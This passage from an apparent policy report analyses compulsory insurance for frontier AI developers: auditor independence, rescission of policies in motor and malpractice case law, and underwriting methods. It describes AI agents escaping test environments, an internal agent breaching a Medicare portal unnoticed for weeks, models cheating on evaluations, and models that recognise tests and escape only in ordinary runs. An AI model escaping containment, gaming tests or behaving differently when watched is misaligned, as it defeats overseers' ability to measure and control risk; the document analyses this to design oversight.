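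Ball would deter lenient auditors by punishing their clients too. If the government revoked an auditor's licence, every developer that auditor had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid an auditor known to be lax. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and officials might hesitate to use it. If three of the largest developers shared an auditor, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits because of one developer's failure.

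Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to revoke an auditor's licence if a model the auditor had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The auditor could keep its licence if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. This rewards auditors for reporting weaknesses, but it might also encourage them to list every one they can think of, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

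How well revocation works depends on how often the government catches bad audits. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year in profit from each of five developers, and its licence is worth $50 million in future profits. One developer has weak containment, which adds one percentage point to its yearly chance of a $500 million accident, and it will hire another auditor if this one objects. If the government revokes licences only after accidents, overlooking the problem costs the auditor an average of 0.01 × $50 million, or $500,000 a year, which is less than the $2 million a year it would lose by objecting.

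An insurer that had sold this developer a $500 million policy would lose an average of $5 million a year by overlooking the same problem. But suppose government engineers repeat some of the auditor's tests and have a 10% chance each year of exposing its leniency. The auditor then expects to lose another $5 million a year (0.1 × $50 million). Regular checks can therefore give an auditor about as much reason to be careful as an insurer has.

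Weil doubts that the government could check the auditors. He argues that if it had enough experts to do so, it would have little need for the auditors. His argument seems too strong, since repeating a sample of tests takes far fewer people than auditing every developer. But the checkers would still have to understand the models and withstand pressure from very powerful companies.

Another possible remedy is to make auditors liable for false or careless reports. IAPP's *A view from DC* reported that the June draft of the federal legislation shielded auditors from liability. In their July summary, the sponsors don't mention a shield and say the bill prohibits material misrepresentations in an auditor's report. Liability would help with ordinary carelessness, but an auditing firm worth $50 million can't pay for a $500 million accident, and it would run out of money for damages long before the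 developer did. Lawmakers could require auditors to carry professional liability insurance, but they would then be depending on insurers again.

The most direct answer to Weil is to stop developers from choosing and paying their auditors. Anthropic has proposed going part of the way, according to the California committee's analysis, by funding evaluators with government money or a common fund so that they don't depend financially on any one developer. The laws and bills mostly do less. SB 813 lets a developer pay its auditor at market rates, and the FRONTIER Act lets it pay its annual auditor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. Neither stops a developer from hiring a more agreeable auditor the following year.

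### The Gujarat experiment

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this remedy on polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required certain factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factories chose and paid the auditors, but the state's pollution regulator had to approve them.

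The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the existing system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of these factories. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their figures matched the engineers'.

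Under the existing system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in a factory's smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

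This is good evidence that auditors can be made honest without insurance, since none of them had to pay for the damage that pollution did. It also supports Weil's criticism of auditors whom developers hire, because government approval had not kept the auditors honest under the old system. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the common pool and how much from the repeated measurements or the accuracy bonus. A legislature that adopted only the pool might get a smaller improvement.

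The method should work for some of the facts that AI developers fail to report. A regulator could assign an auditor to search a developer's training logs for break-ins, then have a second auditor search a sample of them. If the first auditor missed the Medicare breach and the second found it, the first could lose pay or its licence. Auditors could check in the same way whether a developer had run its containment tests, or how long its staff took to notice an escape.

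A reform like Gujarat's would work much less well for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. In Gujarat, engineers could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again. If one AI auditor puts the yearly risk at 1% and another at 4%, the regulator can't take a measurement to find out which is right. The Gujarat auditors also generally knew how to measure pollution, and the reform gave them a reason to report what they found, but better incentives won't help an AI auditor who doesn't know whether a model is dangerous.

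The small number of developers is another difficulty. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, so the researchers could move auditors around and find patterns in their errors. The FRONTIER Act's stricter audits would probably apply to only a handful of companies. An auditor assigned to one of them might hope to work there later, and the company might object to showing its most valuable secrets to someone it hadn't chosen.

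Weil concedes that insurance doesn't obviously do better on the most extreme risks. Its advantage is clearest for harms that nobody can measure in advance but that happen often enough to produce claims. If an auditor badly underestimates how often criminals will use a model to attack hospitals, a second auditor may make the same mistake. An insurer that makes this mistake will start losing money within a few years, provided the hospitals can successfully sue the developer. Ball's proposal to protect developers from lawsuits over misuse would remove those claims.

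## Whether an insurer can void compulsory cover

An insurer that underestimated how often criminals use a model to attack hospitals might avoid paying the claims by rescinding the policy, if it found that the developer had lied in its application. The hospitals would then have to collect from the developer alone. The threat of rescission is supposed to keep developers honest. But governments make insurance compulsory so that victims get paid, and courts have often refused to let insurers void compulsory cover at a victim's expense.

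Most of the cases are about car crashes, and the rest involve doctors, lawyers and employers. What they imply for AI developers is inference.

### The American motor cases

The Arkansas Supreme Court stated in *Ferrell v. Columbia Mutual Casualty Insurance Company* (1991) that an insurer can't use a policyholder's fraud to void compulsory motor cover retroactively against victims who had no part in the fraud. The insurer can only cancel the policy from then on. The court wrote that every court to consider the question had protected such victims. It repeated two arguments from a Pennsylvania case: an unscrupulous insurer could threaten to void the policy to push victims into smaller settlements, and an insurer that sells instant cover to attract customers could have checked the application first.

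But the Arkansas court said it wasn't deciding that question, because the case had no such victim. Kenneth Ferrell hadn't told Columbia Mutual about his family's traffic violations. Three days after he bought the policy, his daughter ran a stop sign, and the crash took $11,500 off the value of her car. No law required the family to insure against damage to their own car, so the court let Columbia Mutual rescind. It added that courts can split a policy, enforcing the compulsory part and voiding the rest.

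The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Citizens United Reciprocal Exchange v. Perez* (2015) did involve a victim. When Sabrina Perez applied to the insurer, CURE, she didn't mention that Luis Machuca, the father of her children, lived with her. CURE would not have sold her the policy had it known of his poor driving record. Within a month, Machuca was driving her car when an accident injured Dexter Green.

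The court let CURE void the policy against Perez but made it pay Green up to $10,000, the injury cover Perez had bought. Lower courts had set the figure at $15,000, the minimum in New Jersey's standard policy, but Perez had chosen a cheaper "basic" policy in which injury cover was optional. If she hadn't taken the option, CURE would have owed Green nothing. The court reasoned that a policyholder's fraud shouldn't increase what a victim can collect.

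In California, whether an insurer can void a policy depends on how the insurer behaved. In *Barrera v. State Farm* (California Supreme Court, 1969), Anthony Alves had wrongly said in his April 1958 application that his licence had not been suspended in the past five years. State Farm could have checked his driving record for 25 cents, or run a full investigation for $3.35. It did neither, even when it paid a claim on the policy that September. In November 1959 Alves's wife hit a pedestrian, Eva Barrera. State Farm then looked up the record and rescinded the policy, almost two years after selling it.

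The court held that a motor insurer must reasonably investigate an applicant within a reasonable time after issuing a policy. If it fails to, it can't rescind the policy against a victim who has won a judgment against the driver. Otherwise an insurer could collect premiums for years and look for mistakes only when it faced a large claim. An insurer that did investigate properly would keep its right to rescind, even against a victim. The court sent the case back for a trial judge to decide whether State Farm had acted reasonably, considering the cost of the check, how easily the insurer could get the information, and the administrative burden.

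A court applying this test to frontier AI might be lenient with the insurer, because evidence of past break-ins is mostly in the developer's own logs. State Farm's $3.35 investigation for a $10,000 policy would scale to about $168,000 for a $500 million policy, which probably wouldn't pay for much of a search through old training runs. But if a reporting law created a government register of AI incidents, an insurer could check it about as easily as a driving record and would have little excuse for not doing so.

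### Where the protection stops

States differ in how much they protect victims. A 2012 survey by the lawyer David Childers found that several states either forbid insurers to rescind a motor policy after an innocent person has been hurt, or let them void only the cover above the legal minimum. His examples include Alabama, Connecticut and Massachusetts.

In *Bazzi v Sentinel Insurance Company* (2018), a majority of the Michigan Supreme Court held that insurers could rescind motor policies obtained by fraud even when an innocent person had a claim. But insurers have no absolute right to rescind. Secrest Wardle's *Balancing the Equities* (2018) explains that if the victim and the insurer are equally innocent, the trial judge must decide which of them should bear the loss.

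An insurer that failed to make basic checks can also lose under this test. The State Bar of Michigan's *MemberSelect Ins. Co. v. Estate of Clancy* (2026) summarises a case in which a drunk driver killed someone with his truck. A woman had added the truck to her policy without disclosing that the driver owned it and lived with her. The appeals court held that her insurer should bear the loss, because it had never asked who owned the truck and could have found out with a simple title search.

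Outside motor insurance, victims may get nothing when an insurer voids a policy. The New Jersey Supreme Court decided *DeMarco v. Stoddard* (2015) less than four months after its *Perez* decision. State law required Sean Stoddard, a New Jersey podiatrist, to carry $1 million of malpractice cover. He bought it from a Rhode Island association by falsely stating that at least 51% of his practice was in Rhode Island. After a patient, Thomas DeMarco, sued him over a foot operation, the association rescinded the policy. Stoddard told DeMarco's lawyer that he had no assets and that suing him would be "a waste of time".

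The court held by five votes to two that the association owed nothing. The majority thought motor insurance was a special case. A New Jersey statute expressly stops insurers from annulling a motor policy after an accident, and the state also provides other sources of money for people hit by uninsured drivers. The legislature had done neither for patients. The majority also worried that making insurers pay would condone fraud, and noted that insurers could already void lawyers' compulsory cover.

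The dissenters replied that the association, unlike the patient, could have caught the lie. Stoddard's applications gave New Jersey telephone numbers, and one gave a New Jersey office address. The dissenters would have made the association pay up to $500,000. They seem right about who could have prevented the problem, but a court that reads the law as the majority did will protect victims only if the legislature requires it to.

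Like New Jersey, Arizona has allowed this. Childers cites a case there in which the court set aside an injured worker's compensation award because the employer, a helicopter company, had misled the state insurance fund. Employers generally have to carry workers' compensation insurance, too.

A court could easily treat AI cover like Stoddard's policy rather than like motor insurance, because the sums would be large and there might be no other fund for victims. Stoddard's insurer was also a joint underwriting association, the kind of pool that Trout proposes if developers don't form a mutual. The majority treated this as another reason not to follow the motor cases, since some of these pools lose money. On the other hand, most victims of an AI accident would be strangers to the developer, like a pedestrian hit by a car, and would have had even less chance than DeMarco to protect themselves.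 A legislature could avoid the dispute by stating in the mandate that a false application doesn't affect victims' claims.

### British and European motor law

British motor insurers could once more easily refuse to pay a victim because their customer had lied to get the policy. *Third party motor claims* (Bevan, New Law Journal, 2017) says that two Court of Appeal decisions had allowed this, but that a recent European ruling had put them in doubt. Even after the victim had sued, an insurer could obtain a court declaration that it was entitled to avoid the policy. The government amended the *Road Traffic Act 1988* in 2019, and an insurer must now obtain the declaration before the accident. An insurer that discovers the lie too late has to pay the victim, though it can try to recover the money from its customer.

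In the European ruling, *Fidelidade*, the Court of Justice held in 2017 that an insurer can't use the invalidity of a motor policy against accident victims. France then put the rule in its insurance code, according to the legal publisher Lextenso (2025). The court went further in 2024. Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union rules that insurance company cannot refuse* describes a Frenchman who was hurt as a passenger in his own car. He had made a false declaration to his insurer, Matmut, but the court held that Matmut couldn't rely on it even against him, unless he had abused his rights. In New Jersey, by contrast, Machuca got nothing for his own injuries because the trial court found that he was part of the fraud.

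Belanić (2026), in *How Does the Court of the EU Understand the Nullity*, explains that each EU country decides when an insurance contract is valid, as long as its rules don't restrict the rights of injured third parties. An insurer may therefore have to pay victims even if the contract is void under national law. The EU court's rulings interpret motor insurance law, so they wouldn't automatically apply to AI. Treaties on oil pollution, however, also limit the defences that insurers can use against victims.

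### What a liar loses when the insurer has to pay

The law can protect victims and still penalize lying, because an insurer can pay the victims and then sue the policyholder. The California court said State Farm could do this to Alves.

In the earlier example, the developer had to buy a $500 million policy, had a 4% yearly chance of a claim, and saved $18 million by hiding its agents' escapes. If the insurer proves the lie and can rescind the policy, the victims collect $500 million from the developer. If the insurer proves the lie but must still pay the victims, it recovers the $500 million from the developer. A developer that can afford this loses the same amount either way, so lying pays under both rules if the chance of proof is below 90%.

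A developer that can pay only $100 million gains by lying under either rule. Victims bear the other $400 million if the insurer can rescind the policy, and the insurer bears it otherwise.

One insurer told the New Jersey court in *DeMarco* that paying patients in these cases would encourage applicants to commit fraud. That would be true if the insurer couldn't recover the money from the applicant who lied. But rescission does little to deter an applicant with no assets either, because the lost insurance would mainly have paid the injured patient, as Stoddard's would have.

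In practice, the insurer's right to recover its payout from the developer may be a weaker threat than rescission. The insurer has to pay first and then sue, perhaps for years, while the developer moves or spends its money. The insurer may also be reluctant to sue one of its few customers. Lawyers who negotiate limits on rescission would presumably also ask the insurer to promise not to seek recovery, though a mandate could forbid such promises.

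Neither rule deters a developer from lying to its insurer about the risk of the largest accidents. Suppose a developer has $2 billion to pay claims with, and its model does $3 billion of damage. If the developer told the truth, the insurer pays $500 million, and the developer owes the other $2.5 billion and goes bankrupt. If it lied, it owes the whole $3 billion and also goes bankrupt, so the lie costs it nothing extra.

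Let *A* be what the developer can pay, *D* the damage and *L* the policy limit. If the damage is at least as large as the limit, being caught in a lie adds

min(*A*, *D*) − min(*A*, *D* − *L*)

to the developer's loss. In this example the lie costs $500 million if the damage is $2 billion and $300 million if it is $2.2 billion. At $2.5 billion or more, it costs nothing. The threat therefore disappears in the catastrophes that supporters of a mandate worry about most.

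Recovery can also hurt victims after a very large accident, because the insurer competes with them for the developer's remaining assets. In the $3 billion case, after the insurer pays $500 million, the victims are still owed $2.5 billion and the insurer seeks its $500 million back from the developer. If they share the developer's $2 billion in proportion to their claims, the insurer takes about $333 million that would otherwise have gone to victims. A mandate could prevent this by making the insurer wait until the victims have been paid in full.

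### Whether the insurer would check sooner

An insurer that can rescind has less reason to check an application before it sells the policy. Suppose the insurer in the example collected a $6 million premium and would have an 80% chance of proving the lie after a claim. If it can rescind, it expects to pay 0.04 × 0.2 × $500 million, or $4 million a year, so it makes $2 million before expenses even though the developer deceived it. If it had known the truth, it would have charged $24 million, expected to pay $20 million, and made $4 million. Finding out in advance is therefore worth only $2 million to it, ignoring the small chance that it has to refund the premium.

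If the insurer has to pay the victims, and the developer can repay only $100 million, the insurer's expected cost is 0.04 × ($500 million − 0.8 × $100 million), or $16.8 million, so it expects to lose $10.8 million on the policy. Finding out in advance is now worth $14.8 million. A $3 million investigation would be worthwhile even if only one applicant in four lied like this. If the insurer could rescind, the same investigation would not be worth the money.

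This effect is much weaker for a developer rich enough to repay the whole claim. The insurer would have the same 80% chance of recovering $500 million, so it would again have little reason to look closely. It might still do so to avoid a long and expensive lawsuit, but the rule would make insurers most careful about developers with the least money.

An insurer's right to rescind can discourage it from looking closely at the policyholder. Childers reports that in Arizona, an insurer can't rescind if it had enough information to make a reasonable person inquire further. It also loses the right if it discovers the policyholder's lie and carries on as if the policy were valid. An insurer that monitored a developer's agents every day could collect a lot of information that would later prevent it from rescinding. If it couldn't void the policy in the first place, it would have less reason to avoid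 collecting that information.

Insurers could react by raising prices or refusing to sell. Two trade groups told the New Jersey court that protecting patients would make professional cover harder to get. In AI, honest developers might pay higher premiums to cover losses that insurers couldn't recover from developers who lied.

### Comparing the remedies

A developer that lies faces rescission or recovery only if there is a claim, which in the example happens in 4% of years. The insurer can cancel future cover, and a regulator can fine the developer, whenever someone discovers the lie. If the chance of discovery without an accident is 10% a year, a penalty of more than $180 million is enough to outweigh the $18 million saving.

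Cancellation could quickly cost a large developer that much, because under a mandate it can't legally operate without cover. Anthropic's revenue, which Reuters reported at $65 billion a year, is about $180 million a day. A government might not enforce a shutdown of a service that many businesses and hospitals use, but cancellation would still worry a developer far more than losing a $500 million policy.

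The effects in this table are inferences from the example and the court cases. "The loss" is the part of an accident that the insurance would have covered if the application had been true.

| Remedy for a false statement | Who bears the loss | How strongly it deters lying |
|---|---|---|
| Full rescission | The developer, then the victims if it can't pay | Fairly strongly if the developer can pay the whole claim; hardly at all if it is close to insolvent |
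| Insurer pays and recovers from the developer | The developer, then the insurer | About as strongly as full rescission, or somewhat less if recovery is slow |
| Rescission only above the compulsory minimum | The insurer up to the minimum; above it, the developer and then the victims | Not at all if the developer bought only the minimum; more if it bought a lot of extra cover |
| Cancellation for the future | The insurer, for accidents before the cancellation | Very strongly if no other insurer will sell a policy and the government enforces the mandate |
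| Regulatory fine | The insurer | Strongly if the fine exceeds the saving divided by the chance of discovery, and the developer can pay it |
| Personal liability of the person who signed | The insurer, less whatever the signatory can pay | Possibly strongly, even if the company is insolvent; weakly if the form asks only what the signatory knows |

A legislature could combine several of these options. The insurer would pay victims up to the compulsory minimum whatever the application said, then recover what it could from the developer. Cancellation and fines would deal with lies discovered before anyone is hurt. Victims would no longer lose compensation because a developer lied, and the developer would risk at least as much as it does under full rescission.

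Personal liability is a useful addition because an executive may have a lot to lose even when the company doesn't. No executive could repay $500 million, but a ban from running an AI company would be a serious threat. The executive would also need a duty to make reasonable inquiries before signing, to prevent them from escaping liability by deliberately staying ignorant.

The choice of insurer matters here too. If a developer's captive insurer paid the victims and then recovered the money from the developer, the developer would be paying itself back. The members of Trout's mutual might be too eager to cancel a competitor's policy, since that would put the competitor out of business. A regulator would probably have to approve any cancellation.

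## Whether underwriters can assess a frontier model

An insurer that must pay victims even if the developer's application was false has good reason to examine the developer before selling it a policy. The examination helps only if it produces useful information. Insurers already assess AI products, but nearly all of this work concerns businesses that use AI or build products on it. Little of it would help an underwriter judge whether a frontier developer's next model might cause a catastrophe.

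### What AI insurers test in 2026

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, has written a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist, quoted in Fortune (2025), compared the standard to SOC 2, a security certificate that businesses often want from their software suppliers. According to Schellman, a firm that audits companies against the standard, AIUC runs the technical tests itself, attacking the working product to see whether the product invents facts, leaks data, misuses its tools or obeys malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads. The company being audited chooses an auditor, who then reviews the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard.

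ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category, according to AiNews. If its agents passed them all, and the tests were a fair sample of ordinary use, ElevenLabs could claim with 95% confidence that they fail in each category less than about once in 140 attempts. The tests are deliberately hostile, so the real failure rate is probably lower. This is useful to a shop worried about a voice agent that promises refunds it can't give, but it is almost no evidence about a failure that would be disastrous even if it happened once in ten million conversations.

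AIUC-1 includes a requirement to "implement or document guardrails" against catastrophic misuse, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. A business that rents its model from OpenAI can reasonably document the safeguards it relies on, but an insurer covering OpenAI would need to know whether those safeguards work. AIUC also has a conflict of interest, because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. How strict it stays may depend on how much of each loss it bears.

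Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold cover for AI errors since 2018. Its aiSure policies back a promise about how well a model performs, and Munich Re does its own technical checks before it accepts a product. The Royal Gazette describes a version sold with the insurer Mosaic, which pays when a system misses an accuracy target agreed between the provider and its customer. In one of Munich Re's examples, a bank wants to use its own models to value homes for mortgages. An underwriter could run those models on thousands of homes that have already sold and count the errors, which would give it something like a loss history before it sold the policy. Munich Re describes this kind of insurance as suited to "high frequency, low severity events", whereas a frontier catastrophe would be rare and severe.

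Other products come from Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of investors insure unusual risks. Armilla sells AI liability policies on behalf of Lloyd's insurers, and Lloyd's lists Armilla's skills as model evaluation, auditing and due diligence. Chaucer, the lead insurer on one of Armilla's policies, says the policy covers false outputs, models whose performance deteriorates, and legal defence costs. Under a newer arrangement between the two companies, Armilla's policy covers harmful actions by an AI agent only if there was no "cyber event", and Chaucer's cyber policy covers breaches. If an agent broke into another company's server, the two could easily disagree about which policy applied.

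Testudo, another Lloyd's firm, seems to look least closely at the model. Its chief executive told S&P Global that it can quote a price within an hour, based on "high-level factors" such as who made the underlying model and what the customer uses it for. It also scans American lawsuits to see where claims are coming from. Its policy covers third-party claims over AI-generated output, according to FinTech Global's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m*. This is a sensible way to insure a retailer with a chatbot. But if the chatbot runs on an OpenAI model, Testudo learns only that OpenAI made the model, and somebody else would have to find out whether OpenAI is careful.

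### Cover for the developers themselves

Frontier developers buy some specialised insurance. A Wall Street Journal story, republished by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, reports that this helps them reassure regulators and investors, because even a small policy shows that an outsider has assessed the risk. Insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how frequently the system makes errors. But the policy limits are small compared with what the largest developers could owe. An insurer that can lose at most $50 million has no reason to estimate whether an accident would cost $1 billion or $100 billion.

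A developer's policy can also exclude the risks a mandate is meant to cover. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* warns that an AI policy may apply only to a model the buyer has named in advance, and only while that model is used for its stated purpose. Other policies exclude systems whose workings the policyholder can't explain. Anthropic tells investors that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", so an insurer might argue that such an exclusion applies to every frontier model.

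The Centre for the Governance of AI is fairly optimistic about insurance for ordinary AI agents and thinks policies worth billions are achievable by 2030. But its *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats catastrophes from frontier AI separately and says they will need purpose-built instruments.

To underwrite a frontier model's catastrophic risks, an insurer would need a list of ways a catastrophe could happen, with a probability and a cost for each. It would also need evidence that the developer's safeguards work, and it would have to hear about important changes before the policy came up for renewal.

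### Writing down disasters that haven't happened

American insurers already estimate their losses from hypothetical disasters. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes a request that the federal terrorism insurance programme sent to insurers in 2024. The programme asked each insurer to estimate its losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium exploded at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It also specified the wind speed and direction.

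An insurer can estimate its losses from the bomb because it knows which buildings and employers it covers downwind. The passage doesn't deal with how likely the bomb is, so it is a precedent for estimating the cost of an AI catastrophe but not its probability.

Carpenter and colleagues want teams to write AI scenarios in similar detail, and underwriters, preferably independent of those teams, to estimate how likely and how costly each scenario would be. Independence seems wise, because someone who has spent a month writing a scenario may come to find it too believable. The researchers hope to correct two opposite mistakes. Analysts who look only at past losses miss anything worse than they have already seen. A vague fear, on the other hand, can seem more plausible than it should, and writing out every step may show how many things would have to go wrong.

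Some lists of AI risks already exist. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, and CyberCube's *AI Catastrophe Risk* sorts AI-related losses into six families of events. Estimating the probability of each threat or event is harder.

### Building a price from its parts

An underwriter with no past catastrophes to count can split a scenario into steps and estimate each one. Suppose a developer wants a one-year, $500 million policy (the figures here are invented). The underwriter worries that one of the developer's internal agents will escape its test environment and disable software that many hospitals use.

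| Step | Estimate | Running result | Who has the best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal agent runs in a year | 1 million | 1 million runs | The developer |
| Chance that an agent escapes | 1 in 100,000 | 10 escapes a year | The developer |
| Chance that staff fail to stop it before it attacks an outside system | 20% | 2 attacks a year | The developer |
| Chance that the attack disables software many hospitals use | 2% | 1 every 25 years | Security researchers and the software's maker |
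| Chance that victims win at least $500 million | 25% | 1 every 100 years | Hospitals, lawyers and insurers |

The yearly chance of a claim is about 1%, so with the earlier 20% loading the premium is about $6 million.

Each figure has to be the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. An agent capable enough to escape is probably also better than average at avoiding notice. If staff miss 80% of these agents instead of 20%, the premium roughly quadruples.

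Now suppose the escape rate could be ten times higher or ten times lower.

| Escape rate | Yearly chance of a claim | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | $0.6 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | $6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | $57 million |

If the underwriter finds the three rates equally plausible, it should charge the average of the three premiums, or about $21 million. That is three and a half times the premium at the middle rate, almost entirely because of the worst case. A developer whose true rate is 1 in 100,000 pays an extra $15 million a year because the underwriter can't tell which rate is right.

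The underwriter can narrow the range by looking at the developer's records. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends using Bayesian statistics, starting with expert opinion and adjusting it as evidence arrives. Suppose the insurer picks 20,000 of the developer's past runs at random and has specialists read the logs. If they find no escapes, the highest rate becomes unlikely and the premium falls to about $7 million. If they find two, the highest rate is probably right and the premium rises to about $54 million.

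A developer would save about $47 million a year by removing those two runs from the sample, so the insurer has to choose the sample. The insurer also has to see the original logs, because the developer could leave the same two runs out of a summary.

### Published attempts to measure AI risk

Malcolm Murray and others at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, have built more careful models of this kind with outside experts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe nine types of cyberattack and estimate, for each, the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage. They first use past cases and threat reports to estimate these numbers for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then estimate how each number would change if the attackers had a model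 with a certain score on two hacking benchmarks. A computer repeatedly draws values for all the inputs to produce a range of possible losses instead of a single figure.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of the time increased the expected damage. But the team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, which would include setting a premium. The nine cybersecurity experts who supplied estimates for one scenario disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts, and these gave lower estimates of total risk, with less uncertainty. An insurer that used models to save money on specialists could therefore underestimate the risk and be too confident in its estimate.

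The experts' estimates also varied more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so an insurer would have the least reliable figures for the most capable models. The reports deal with people who misuse AI, so an underwriter wouldn't find in them the probability that an agent escapes on its own. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls risk modelling for frontier AI "nascent" and says the limits of expert judgement in this field have not been studied enough.

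Insurers can sell policies even when estimates of the potential loss differ by a factor of ten. Trout collected estimates of the cost of a catastrophic cyberattack, and thinks they may differ by up to that much even after adjusting for their different definitions. Insurers still cover some of that risk. They usually charge 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit for cyber cover, but insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of frontier AI cover might cost 6% to 10% of the limit.

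If an insurer adds a 20% loading, an annual premium of 8% of the policy limit implies that it expects to pay out the full limit about once every 15 years. That figure probably reflects fear of the unknown more than a considered estimate. The insurer may well make money at that price, but if it charges every developer 8%, none of them gets a lower premium for being candid.

### What a test result can tell an underwriter

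Independent tests don't always give a clear answer even about what a model can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, publishes "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

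The higher figure is about 25 times the lower one, and someone would have to decide which to use when estimating how capable an escaped agent would be. An underwriter shouldn't multiply the premium by 25, though, because a time horizon isn't the chance of a disaster. The cheating may be more informative than either figure, since a model that breaks the rules of a test may also break the rules of its test environment.

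Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Suppose an agent escapes once in 10,000 ordinary runs, but recognises nine out of ten tests and never escapes in those. It will escape once in 100,000 test runs. An insurer that relied on the tests would charge $6 million for a risk that should cost $57 million, and more tests of the same kind would only make the insurer more confident in the wrong price. Logs of ordinary work are better evidence because the agent had less reason to think it was being tested.

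Logs can't show what a new model will do, and someone has to notice the escapes recorded in them. OpenAI took weeks to do so in the case of the Medicare breach.

### What an insurer could see for itself

Without the developer's help, an insurer can read lawsuits, news reports and disclosures to investors, and test any model that the public can use. But in the hospital example, the evidence for the first three steps comes almost entirely from the developer. Testing public products would also reveal little about agents that a developer runs only internally, like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

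Some of the most capable models aren't open to the public. *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) describes a warning from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re about Mythos, which Anthropic released only under restricted access. Gallagher Re asks how insurers can price coverage for a model that independent experts can't examine. Anthropic may have had good safety reasons for the restriction, but underwriters still have to rely on the company to tell them what the model does.

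Independent evaluators would bring expertise that most insurers lack, but an evaluator invited by the developer sees only what the developer allows. CSIS proposes that governments license verifiers and speed up the standards they would check, which it says would turn AI underwriting "from guesswork into engineering". Weil would let the insurer hire the evaluator, which gives the evaluator a better reason to investigate thoroughly. Under both proposals, the evaluator would still need access to the right records.

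The insurer could write that access into the policy. The policy could let its specialists choose which logs to read, interview engineers without their managers, and test unreleased models with the safeguards off. It could also require the developer to keep its logs, since a company that deletes them after a month can't produce them for later review. If insurance were compulsory and only one insurer provided it, a frontier developer would have to accept these terms.

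Reviewing the logs would be expensive but probably worth the cost. If a specialist can read the log of one run for $100, a sample of 20,000 runs costs $2 million. In the example, a clean result lowers the premium by about $14 million. An insurer could save money by having an AI model read the logs, but the insurer would then rely on one model to assess another, perhaps from the same developer.

Access also creates a legal risk for the insurer, because a court applying the UK's Insurance Act might decide that the insurer already knew everything in the logs it had obtained. The policy should therefore say that having access to a record doesn't count as knowing its contents.

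### When the model changes

An assessment can go out of date within months. Suppose the developer pays the $6 million premium and, three months later, switches all its internal work to a new model that escapes ten times as often. The insurer's expected payout for the year rises from $5 million to about $37 million, and the insurer has no chance to object unless the policy requires the developer to report the switch.

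Weil compares this to workers' compensation, where an insurer bases the premium on the employer's estimated payroll and adjusts it at the end of the year. An AI insurer could do the same with the number of agent runs or the amount of computing power. That would work if the developer only did more of what it was already doing. It would not account for a change that made each run more dangerous, and an adjustment at the end of the year would come too late to prevent an accident.

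The insurer would therefore want notice before certain changes, as Weil proposes. Some are easy to define. A policy can state how much computing power counts as a new frontier training run, and the cloud provider could confirm how much the developer used. A duty to report capabilities beyond those the insurer evaluated is harder to enforce, because the developer discovers them first and decides whether they qualify.

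Weil's examples also omit the case where a developer takes a model the insurer has already evaluated, switches off its safeguards and gives it internet access. The Medicare breach suggests that a policy should require notice of this too.

A policy that covers only listed models avoids the pricing problem, because the insurer doesn't pay for a model it hasn't assessed. Victims would bear the risk that the developer forgot to update the list, or chose not to. A mandate could make the insurer pay for accidents caused by unlisted models and let it recover the money from the developer, as with a false application.

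Insurers would have to review frontier models quickly. CompliancePoint says a well-prepared organisation may get AIUC-1 certification in 5 to 10 weeks. If a review took that long, a developer that trained a new model every three months would spend much of the year waiting for its insurer. It would press for a lighter review or argue that its changes were too small to report.

### Recognised risks and surprises

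Supporters of compulsory insurance point out that insurers have often covered new risks before they had data. Weil mentions early satellite launches and the nuclear insurance pools of 1957, which set premiums for reactors that had never melted down. He says an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to offer coverage, not the exact probability of a catastrophe.

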